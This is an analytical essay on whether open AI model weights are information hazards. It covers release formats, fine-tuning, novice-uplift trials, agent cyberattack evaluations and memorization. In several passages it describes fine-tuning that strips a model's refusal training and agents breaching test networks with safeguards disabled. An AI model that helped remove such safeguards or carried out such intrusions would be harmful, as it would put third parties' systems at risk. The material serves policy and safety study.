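# Model Weights and Code as Information Hazards

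## Information hazards and what a model release contains

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Information Hazards* (2011), and researchers in biology, computer security and artificial intelligence draw on it when they decide what to publish. Most of the thinking behind it concerns things that people read, such as a pathogen's genome, a weapon design, or a hint that one line of attack is worth trying. To cause harm with such information, a reader usually has to understand it, see how it could be used, fill in the steps that the writer left out, and then do the work.

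Using a trained AI model requires much less of the person who obtains it. On Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download, one page offers *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The instructions for running it as a service amount to one command that installs a general-purpose program and another that starts the program with the model's name. Someone who types both on a big enough computer gets a system that can write software and interpret images, without having to learn how it does so. It is an open question whether the existing vocabulary of information hazards covers this transfer of ability with almost no understanding. The answer depends on what Bostrom's terms mean and on what exactly the download contains.

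### Bostrom's definition and his six modes

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a dying mother can be harmed directly by news of her son's death. Worries about AI models mostly concern information that enables someone to cause harm.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but he sets such cases aside because many of the ways falsehood does harm are obvious. He also excludes speech that works as a command, such as a dictator's order to invade, even though it spreads information with terrible results. Neither exclusion causes problems for facts and blueprints. A file of numbers that a computer executes is harder to classify, because it contains no claim that could be true (except,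 perhaps, that training ended with these numbers) and because its effect on the machine is arguably closer to that of an instruction than a report.

Calling information a hazard does not settle whether it should be published. Bostrom says he is not estimating how common or serious these harms are, or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. Whether something is a hazard can also depend on whose interests one considers. When the police learn where a fugitive is hiding, that is an information hazard for the fugitive but good for most other people.

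Bostrom sorts information hazards in two ways. One sorting goes by effect, and includes a few categories for machines. The other goes by the way in which the information passes, and it has six members:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared team needs.
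- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to ideas or data that are already known. If defence planners talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are the place to look.
- A template hazard comes from presenting a model that others can imitate, where what passes on is implicit and not stated. A bad role model is Bostrom's example, since people can copy someone's character without noticing that they are doing it. ("Model" here means a pattern to follow and has nothing to do with AI.)
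- A signaling hazard comes from what an action gives away about the person who performs it. Serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking flaky themselves.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation. A vivid description of an event can stir up mental states that a dry account of the same event would leave alone.

One publication can create several of these hazards at once. Rivals who see a successful weapons test, for instance, learn that the weapon is possible, which Bostrom treats as part of the idea hazard, and where to direct their effort, which is the attention hazard. Drawing attention to material that is already public can do further harm. An adversary has many options and limited time, so pointing out the good ones saves a search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same result, since trying to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable.

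Bostrom wrote about information hazards before anyone could download a capable general-purpose model. Later writers have proposed adding a category called "product hazard" for research that produces software directly usable for harm.

### What a developer can release

"Releasing a model" can mean publishing any of at least six different things, which leave very different amounts of work to the recipient.

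A paper describes how the developers built the model and how well it scored on tests. A reader who wants the model must write the programs, collect the data and pay for the computing. The training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. For a large language model, this runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The training code is the program that turns this material into a model. Somebody with both the data and the code could in principle train the model again, but training a leading model takes a data centre.

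The next component is the weights, the numbers that training produced. Using them requires inference code, a program that loads the weights and passes a user's input through them. Inference code can be as short as a few hundred lines for a simple model, and free libraries already contain it for most common designs. For an unusual design, the developer may supply some of the code. Moonshot AI ships custom code with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the sample command for loading the model includes a setting that gives the user's consent to run that code. The last component is the finished application, such as a chat window, where the user only has to type.

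Releasing the weights reduces difficulty more than releasing the paper, the data or the training code, because someone with only those three still has to train a model.

Developers can release any combination of these parts. The NTIA, a US government agency, reported that weights, code, data and documentation can go out through separate channels, to different people, at different times and under different restrictions. This is why specialists object when journalists and politicians call every downloadable model "open source". The computer scientist James Landay complains about the confusion in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify it, though researchers still disagree about how much of the training process that includes. A developer who publishes only the weights can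 leave the data and the model's history unclear.

### What weights are

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and estimates which token comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, where much of the calculation consists of small sums. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero.

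Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which the unit passes on. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit would pass on zero. The weights therefore determine what the unit passes on for given inputs. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

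Real models do this on an enormous scale. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, lists 93 layers, a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) with a width of 7,168 numbers. A table of weights connecting one list of 7,168 numbers to another of the same length has 7,168 × 7,168 entries, or about 51 million. The whole model has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, much the same thing as weights).

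These values start out random and are then adjusted by a training program, not chosen by a programmer. The program feeds in text, compares the model's scores with the actual next token, and calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. After a vast number of these steps, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else that helps with prediction. From time to time the program saves a copy of all the current values, called a checkpoint. A developer who publishes weights is publishing a checkpoint, usually a late one.

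Nobody can tell what the model can do by reading this file. Reading its 2.8 trillion numbers at one per second would take about 89,000 years, and even that would not help much, because a weight has no meaning apart from the others. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. A layer of only 20 interchangeable units can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so there is no fixed place in the file for, say, knowledge of chemistry.

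Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, can link some internal parts to particular concepts, largely by running the model on many inputs and watching how the parts respond. This gives them far less than a full list of the model's abilities. In practice, people find out what a model can do by testing it, and a test covers only what the testers thought to try. An engineer can usually recognize a bomb from its blueprint, but there is no comparable way to inspect a file of weights, so developers may not know everything contained in the weights they publish.

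### File sizes and the hardware to run them

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage per parameter. Two bytes per parameter is common. Many developers and users reduce this through quantization, which means rounding the weights to less precise numbers and usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

To answer at a useful speed, a computer should hold the weights in the fast memory of its GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that perform many multiplications at once), with room to spare for working data. That gives roughly the following requirements:

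| Parameters | Storage for each | File size | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 bytes | 14 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| 7 billion | Half a byte | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 2 bytes | 140 GB | Two data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, with little room left over |
| 1 trillion | 1 byte | 1 TB | Eight data-centre GPUs with 141 GB each at the very least, and sixteen for long inputs |

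Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter. The chip maker AMD (2026) gives the size of the published checkpoint as about 1.56 TB, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter, and ran it on eight of its MI355X data-centre GPUs. The model's mixture-of-experts design saves less hardware than one might hope. Its layers contain 896 separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and each token passes through only 16 of them plus a few shared parts, so each step uses about 104 billion parameters. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the size of the file, because the next token may need a different 16.

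A person can download the strongest open models but may be unable to run them at home. This protection is doubtful, because anyone can rent suitable machines from a cloud company and small models keep improving. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in August 2025 models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI performance of a year or less before. Hardware requirements therefore seem to delay access to any given level of ability rather than prevent it.

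### Open-weight release and fine-tuning

In an open-weight release, a company publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts.

A developer who publishes the weights gives all that up for good. The NTIA notes that a hosting site can take a model down, but people who already have the files can go on sharing them. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could withdraw it. The biggest models are somewhat easier to restrict after release because they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce than on laptops.

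Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It uses the procedure described above but starts from weights that already work, so thousands of examples may be enough where the original training took trillions of tokens. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a publisher might fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the person who does this can then share the altered copy.

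Fine-tuning can be inexpensive because it doesn't have to change most of the weights. In a popular technique called low-rank adaptation, the user freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, the correction might be the product of two smaller tables, one 7,168 by 16 and the other 16 by 7,168. Together these hold 229,376 numbers, less than half a percent of the 51 million in the original.

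How much a release gives away depends on how capable the model is, and the best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Laboratories may have reached that level sooner with private models. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months according to Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions.

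## How a released model gives its user an ability

A model file produces no results until someone uses it, however close the model comes to the best closed systems. The same is true of a research paper. The two differ in how much the recipient must do and know to get results.

### A paper's reader and a file's user

Suppose two people want the same AI system. One has the paper that describes it and the other has its weights.

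| Step | What the person must know | What the release supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: find it | That the field exists, and which words to search for | A title and a summary |
| Paper: understand it | The field's mathematics and vocabulary | An explanation for specialists |
| Paper: fill the gaps | What experienced builders do without writing it down | Very little |
| Paper: build | Programming, collecting data, running a large training job | A description to work from |
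| Paper: act | How to use the finished system for the purpose | A few examples at best |
| Weights: download | The model's name | The complete result of training |
| Weights: run | How to copy a few commands, and perhaps how to rent a machine | With free inference code, the whole calculation |
| Weights: ask | What one wants, in ordinary language | Background knowledge and the steps in between |
| Weights: act | Whether the answer is good enough, and what to do with it | The answer and, with suitable software, some of the action |

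A person can fail at any step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A reader with a 50% chance at each of the paper's five steps completes all five about 3% of the time. A user with a 90% chance at each of the four steps for weights succeeds about 66% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the share of people who succeed falls over a long series of moderately hard steps.

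Filling the gaps in a paper is often hard. Authors leave out settings they tried and dropped, or how they cleaned their data, sometimes for lack of space and sometimes because they didn't notice how much they relied on these details. A reader has to rediscover them, but a user of the weights doesn't, because the weights already reflect everything the developers did, whether or not they wrote it down.

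A convenient name for such a file is "capability artifact", meaning a file that lets its holder do something by running it, whether or not the holder understands how it works. (Whether that makes it a tool rather than information is a separate dispute.)

A reader who understands a paper's method can repair it and adapt it to other problems, whereas someone who only runs the released weights may learn nothing about the method and loses the ability if they lose the file. The difference may not matter to a person who wants one result this week.

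A capable model can also explain a paper, suggest settings it leaves out and write the programs. Releasing such a model's weights therefore makes other people's papers easier to use, including old ones whose authors reasonably assumed that few readers could use them.

### One translation method, released in five forms

Suppose a librarian in Lisbon speaks only Portuguese. She has a letter in Finnish that a reader in Kenya wants in Swahili. A research group has found a good way to make computers translate and could release the discovery in any of five forms.

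The first is only the idea that a network can learn to translate by training on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, without being given grammar rules. The librarian can't do anything with this idea, but a team of engineers who have spent years writing grammar rules by hand might change their approach the same day.

A paper also describes the network's design. One part of the network turns the Finnish sentence into lists of numbers. Another produces the Swahili sentence one token at a time, calculating at each step which Finnish words matter most for the next token. The paper gives the number of layers, the step size used in training and the test scores. The librarian would still need a programmer, a powerful computer and a great many sentence pairs. Few people translate directly between Finnish and Swahili, so the programmer would probably have to train the network on many languages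 together or translate through English, and would need to know that these methods work.

If a group publishes its training code, others don't have to write their own. Someone who can install software could start the training without understanding the mathematics in the paper. They would still have to find the data, pay for the computing and notice if the training went wrong. A computer science student might manage this for a small model.

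Once she has the weights, she doesn't need to collect data or train a model. She gives the letter to the inference software, which prints the Swahili translation. If the model is a general-purpose one, she can type her request in Portuguese. With an app, she doesn't even have to install anything and can just paste the letter into a window. This helps someone who has never typed a command much more than someone who has. Other people can build the app once the weights are public, so a developer who publishes weights should expect someone to do so.

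The librarian learns neither language, so she can't tell whether the translation is right. She could have the model translate the Swahili into Portuguese and look for nonsense, which would reveal a missing paragraph. But if the model misread a Finnish word in the first translation, both the Swahili and the Portuguese may contain the mistake.

How much she receives also depends on the kind of model. One trained only to translate gives her just that ability, while a general-purpose model also lets her produce software, legal letters and answers to chemistry questions, even if she wanted it only for translation. She may never find out that she has these other abilities.

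### The Goldilocks zone

Each form of release helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain this within a wider framework for weighing the harms and benefits of publication. Publishing a piece of knowledge does little for people who can't apply it, or for people so capable that they would have found it anyway. It has the greatest effect on those in between, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone".

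One way to put this in numbers is to subtract a person's chance of having the ability without the release from the chance of having it afterwards:

gain = P(ability with the release) − P(ability without it)

The following chances are invented, for a model that is expensive to train:

| Recipient | Without a release | With the paper | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 0% | 0% | 50% |
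| Skilled programmers with little money | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| A rich company new to the field | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| A rival laboratory | 90% | 98% | 99% |

The paper helps the rich company most. The company gains 50 percentage points, while the rival laboratory gains 8 and the programmers gain 4. Releasing the weights helps the programmers by 89 points and the novice by 50, but the rival laboratory by only 9.

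In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone has no upper limit and even very capable people benefit. The "script kiddie" case takes its name from slang for unskilled hackers who run programs that others wrote. In this case, the knowledge takes so little skill to apply that the zone extends down to people with almost none.

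An AI publication often contains several kinds of knowledge, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that each matters to a different group of people. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable people who nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't pay for training, and their importance depends on how much computing the training takes.

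That last point concerns money and the point about code concerns skill, but Shevlane and Dafoe place both on a single scale of "capability". Combining them did little harm in 2020, when most people who wanted a language model's weights were programmers who lacked computing power. Current models follow instructions in plain language, and free software runs them, so releasing the weights now saves the recipient money and also reduces the skill they need. Publishing weights now resembles publishing the "easy-to-use tools" that Shevlane and Dafoe list separately.

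People with the skill to build on a partial release can also give the ability to people without that skill. OpenAI at first held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because it was concerned about mass-produced fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe recount how two master's students at Brown University then used what OpenAI had released to build their own version, and published it. People who lacked the skill to do this could then download the students' model.

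### Trials of novices with a chatbot

The novice's 50% in the table was a guess, and a person who can run a model may still fail at the task. Several research groups have tested how much a model helps by giving novices difficult work with and without one. Most of the models were closed, but novices would use an open model of equal ability in much the same way.

The largest trial of AI assistance in a physical biology laboratory found almost no difference in the main result between novices who had AI models and those who did not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Participants worked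 alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did slightly better on other measures. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

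The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results do make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely.

Novices did far better on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that also had expert scores. That comparison may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use a model. The study was also less strict than the laboratory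 trial, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

Participants in these two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Participants in one study had to answer questions, while those in the other had to produce living cells and correct samples.

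*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found little effect in computer security either, although the field should be more favorable for novices because all the work happens on a screen. The research organization RAND ran this randomized trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security exercises, half of them with AI tools. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder exercises, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

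On the easiest exercise, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that models helped them get started, through some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with models encountered refusals, and 40% of those who did had to ask at least three more times. Someone using an open model with its refusals trained away would not lose that time.

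### When the model does the acting

In these trials a person read each of the model's answers and decided what to do next. Software can take over much of that role. An agent is a model connected to a program that runs the commands it writes. The program gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The weights still only produce tokens, which the program turns into actions, and anyone can write such a program or download one.

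RAND repeated the same security exercises with agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with models available in April 2026. The agents solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise did little more than deal with processes that had stopped responding. People with a chatbot had almost always failed the harder exercises, even with eight hours to work on them.

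The later study used newer models and had no novice carrying out the steps, so the improvement can't all be put down to removing the human. The cause of the improvement hardly matters to the user. A would-be attacker used to need malicious code prepared by someone more skilled. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the agent can now write and run such code on demand, and the remaining obstacle for a beginner is installing the agent, which a chatbot can help with.

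These exercises contained weaknesses planted for someone to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two closed models from OpenAI, broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

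*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

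The conditions favored the models. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer would get. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

The test suggests what abilities users would gain if a developer published the weights of a model this capable. It doesn't show that any open model can do the same, because nobody outside OpenAI can download either model. The test was run with safeguards disabled, which makes it a poor guide to OpenAI's public service but more relevant to an open release, since people who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals themselves.

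The best open models have not reached that level. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot AI's open-weight model with a closed model Anthropic released in June 2026. The two models performed about equally on three new test networks, and neither completed the Institute's hardest one.

In July the AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that closed ones had made in the spring. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's results, the lag seems to have broadly held through those jumps. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the same lag would put an open model of similar ability in circulation between about March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a short record, and one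 unusually large advance by the closed laboratories could make it wrong.

Attackers already use weaker open models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September 2026. The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made agent software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. For people who already have the skill, then, a released model may mostly supply labor, since it can keep attacking many targets at once through the night for very little money.

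### What the user still has to supply

Computing power is the most obvious remaining requirement and the easiest to buy, since a user can rent it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the AI Security Institute's costs for one long test run of 100 million tokens: about $85 on one of Anthropic's closed models, $46 on the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models differ in ability, so the cheapest run does not buy the same work, but even $85 would exclude very few people with a serious purpose.

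Skill at questioning a model is harder to acquire. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although many of their problems were visible. Practice did not obviously help, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, which suggests that the novices either failed to get the models' best answers or overruled good ones. Agents reduce this problem because a user who can state the goal no longer has to think of every question along the way.

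Participants in the trials shared the librarian's difficulty of not knowing whether an answer is right. On one laboratory task, the models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner than those without, but their orders were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer or to think of the next question. Experience in a field seems to help people catch mistakes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of contestants who worked with AI, found that faulty reasoning and broken code reduced trust in the models most among contestants who knew the subject well.

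How much this matters depends on whether the task produces a clear sign of success or failure. A program runs or crashes, and a login works or fails. An agent can read that result and try again until it succeeds, so its user doesn't need to judge anything along the way. This is probably part of why agents have advanced so quickly in computer security. Translations and medical opinions give no such signal. In a laboratory, the signal may come only after days of work and may not show which step went wrong.

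Physical work remains the firmest limit on what a model enables its user to do. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think that watching a demonstration may teach skills such as keeping a sample sterile, or seeing whether cells are healthy, better than text does. Their participants also had an easier time than someone working alone would, because they could use a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the tasks were simpler than the real procedures. A person with the same models at home would first have to obtain the equipment and set it up.

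## Whether weights are a data hazard

A downloaded model seems to fit most naturally under data hazards, one of Bostrom's six categories. His two examples, a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, would both fit on a memory stick, as would the weights of a small model. The label matters in practice because governments and laboratories already know roughly how to handle dangerous data. They identify the dangerous item and restrict who can have it. If weights are dangerous data in the same sense, the same approach should work for them.

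### The case for the label

An idea hazard needs no details, so a data hazard presumably arises when people publish the details as well. Few specifications are more detailed than a checkpoint, which records every weight of a particular working network. The idea that a network could learn to find flaws in software, by contrast, helps only people who can build such a network.

Weights also spread the way data does. Anyone who has the file can give away an exact copy and keep the original. Software can confirm that two copies match by comparing their checksums, short codes that almost certainly differ if the files differ at all. A single leaked file can supply everyone who wants a copy, whereas someone has to build another physical weapon for each new owner. Most of the extra risk from an open-weight release comes from this spread, since the developer already had the file.

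Bostrom's definition also does not require the recipient to understand the data. A burglar who overhears the combination of a safe can use it without knowing how locks work, and the combination is a clear case of hazardous data. A user who runs a model without understanding it is in much the same position.

### Whether weights can be true or false

Opponents of the label can object that it applies only to true information, and weights don't seem to be the kind of thing that can be true. A pathogen's sequence describes the pathogen correctly or incorrectly, whereas a weight of 0.5 describes nothing in particular. Nobody can believe a file of weights, doubt it or look for evidence against it.

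But a blueprint isn't an assertion either. It is closer to a set of instructions, and people call it accurate if the device would work when built. Bostrom uses a blueprint as an example, so he seems to count information as true when it works, and released weights do work. A weights file also comes with a claim that anyone with the hardware can check, such as that these numbers, run with this program, produce a model that can write software.

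A more ambitious reply starts from simple statistics. Suppose a doctor measures a thousand young children and finds that height in centimetres is about 77 plus 6 times age in years. The numbers 77 and 6 are not sentences, but they summarize something true about the children, and a formula with 90 in place of 77 would be less accurate. A language model's weights do the same job in a vastly longer formula, which gives the probability of each possible next token:

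P(next token | text so far, w)

Here w is the full set of weights. Training moves w towards values that make real text more probable, so the finished weights are a kind of estimate, and we can measure how good that estimate is.

This fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. Developers later reward the model for answers that people prefer or that pass a test. The weights then no longer estimate how anybody writes, and there may be no fact for them to match. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests makes its weights more dangerous but no less accurate. Random changes to a pathogen's sequence, by contrast, would usually make it both less accurate and less dangerous.

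The truth requirement probably doesn't settle whether weights are a data hazard. Bostrom included it to exclude misinformation, and weights are not misinformation. A literal reading could exclude weights from information hazards altogether, but it would also cast doubt on whether blueprints qualify.

### The comparison with a genetic sequence

A sequence or a blueprint describes the dangerous thing itself, whereas weights produce something dangerous only when a person runs them and asks for it. Someone else can use the same file to translate a letter. This objection is more serious than the one about truth because it concerns what the recipient has.

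Supporters of the label can answer with Bostrom's own example, a viral genome. A genome is a long string written in four letters, and few people could tell a deadly one from a harmless one. It hurts nobody until a machine turns the letters into genetic material and living cells use that material to make a virus. So information can be a data hazard even if almost nobody can read it and it does nothing without machinery.

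This answers the complaint about unreadability. A compressed archive of bomb blueprints is unreadable until a program unpacks it, but no one would call it harmless for that reason. The comparison with DNA is weaker in other respects. Specialists can often recognize a dangerous sequence by comparing it with known ones, and companies that make DNA to order screen orders this way. There is no list of dangerous weights to compare a new file with. A website could recognize an exact copy of a known model from its checksum, but even slight fine-tuning would change the checksum.

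A sequence also leads to one result, so two laboratories that start from the same viral genome and make no mistakes end up with the same virus. Two people who run the same weights can get outputs as different as a poem and a piece of malicious code. This difference isn't decisive, because two visitors to a library can also come away with very different things, and a library is full of data. But the library held each book before anyone asked for it, so the comparison depends on whether a model's answers are, in some sense, already in the file.

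### Memorization and generalization

Some model weights are a data hazard because the model has memorized training text, meaning that someone can recover the text from it. A researcher can test for this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. A long match is strong evidence of memorization, because the model has to get every token right. For example, a passage of 25 words is about 33 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 50%, which is generous for most text it had never seen, the chance of producing the whole passage would be 0.5³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. At 99% per token, the chance would be about 72%.

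Only a small share of the training text can be stored this way. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post criticizing a German court's ruling on the subject, cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. One way to measure this capacity is to train models on random strings. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them.

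At 3.6 bits each, 7 billion parameters could hold about 3.15 GB. A model of that size might train on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60 TB of text. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, the text would be nearly 5,000 times larger than what the parameters could hold.

An average like this is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a particular dangerous document, because such documents can be short. A viral genome of 30,000 letters needs two bits per letter, or 60,000 bits. Storing it at the same rate would take fewer than 17,000 of the 7 billion parameters. Larger models memorize more, and models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in the training data, so a model is more likely to retain a famous song than an obscure laboratory report.

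If a model has memorized a dangerous text, its weights are a data hazard in the ordinary sense, because they store the text and the right prompt will retrieve it.

Generalization is the ability to give answers that were in no training text. Twelve-digit numbers can be paired in about 8 × 10²³ ways, billions of times the number of tokens in any training set, so a model that reliably adds them must have learned some method of addition. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network are a more worrying example. That network was built for the test, so they can hardly have been repeating a published solution.

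Biology has an example closer to Bostrom's. Evo 2 is a model that learned from genomes in much the way that a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, then tested it on sequences from other such viruses that they had kept back. They measured its perplexity, which for a sequence of N letters is

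perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th correct letter. Guessing evenly among four letters gives a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction gives 1. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity on the sequences that the researchers had kept back, so the model had learned something that carried over to viruses outside its training data. (How far it carried over is harder to say, since related viruses share much of their sequence.) The fine-tuned model was also better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

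The library comparison fails here, because nobody had written the answer. Supporters of the data hazard label could still compare weights to a formula that turns any safe's serial number into its combination, with requests in place of serial numbers. Publishing such a formula would surely be a data hazard, even though nobody has worked out most of the combinations.

Unlike the locksmith, who knows what the formula opens, developers may not know everything their weights can produce. The weights are specific data, as Bostrom's definition requires, but they don't pose a specific danger. That makes the label less useful for general abilities than for memorized text, because the usual response to a data hazard starts with identifying the dangerous item. A developer can't find the dangerous part of a weights file by reading it, the way an editor can find a paragraph in a paper and cut it.

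### GEMA v OpenAI and Getty Images v Stability AI

The question of what a model contains also arises in copyright law, where it concerns song lyrics and photographs rather than pathogens. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich, ruling a week apart, gave answers that seem to conflict.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court I agreed. It based its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), on a comparison of the original lyrics with the chatbot's answers to simple prompts. Under German law, a reproduction needs a physical form through which people can perceive the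 work, at least indirectly, and the court held that memorized lyrics in a model meet this test.

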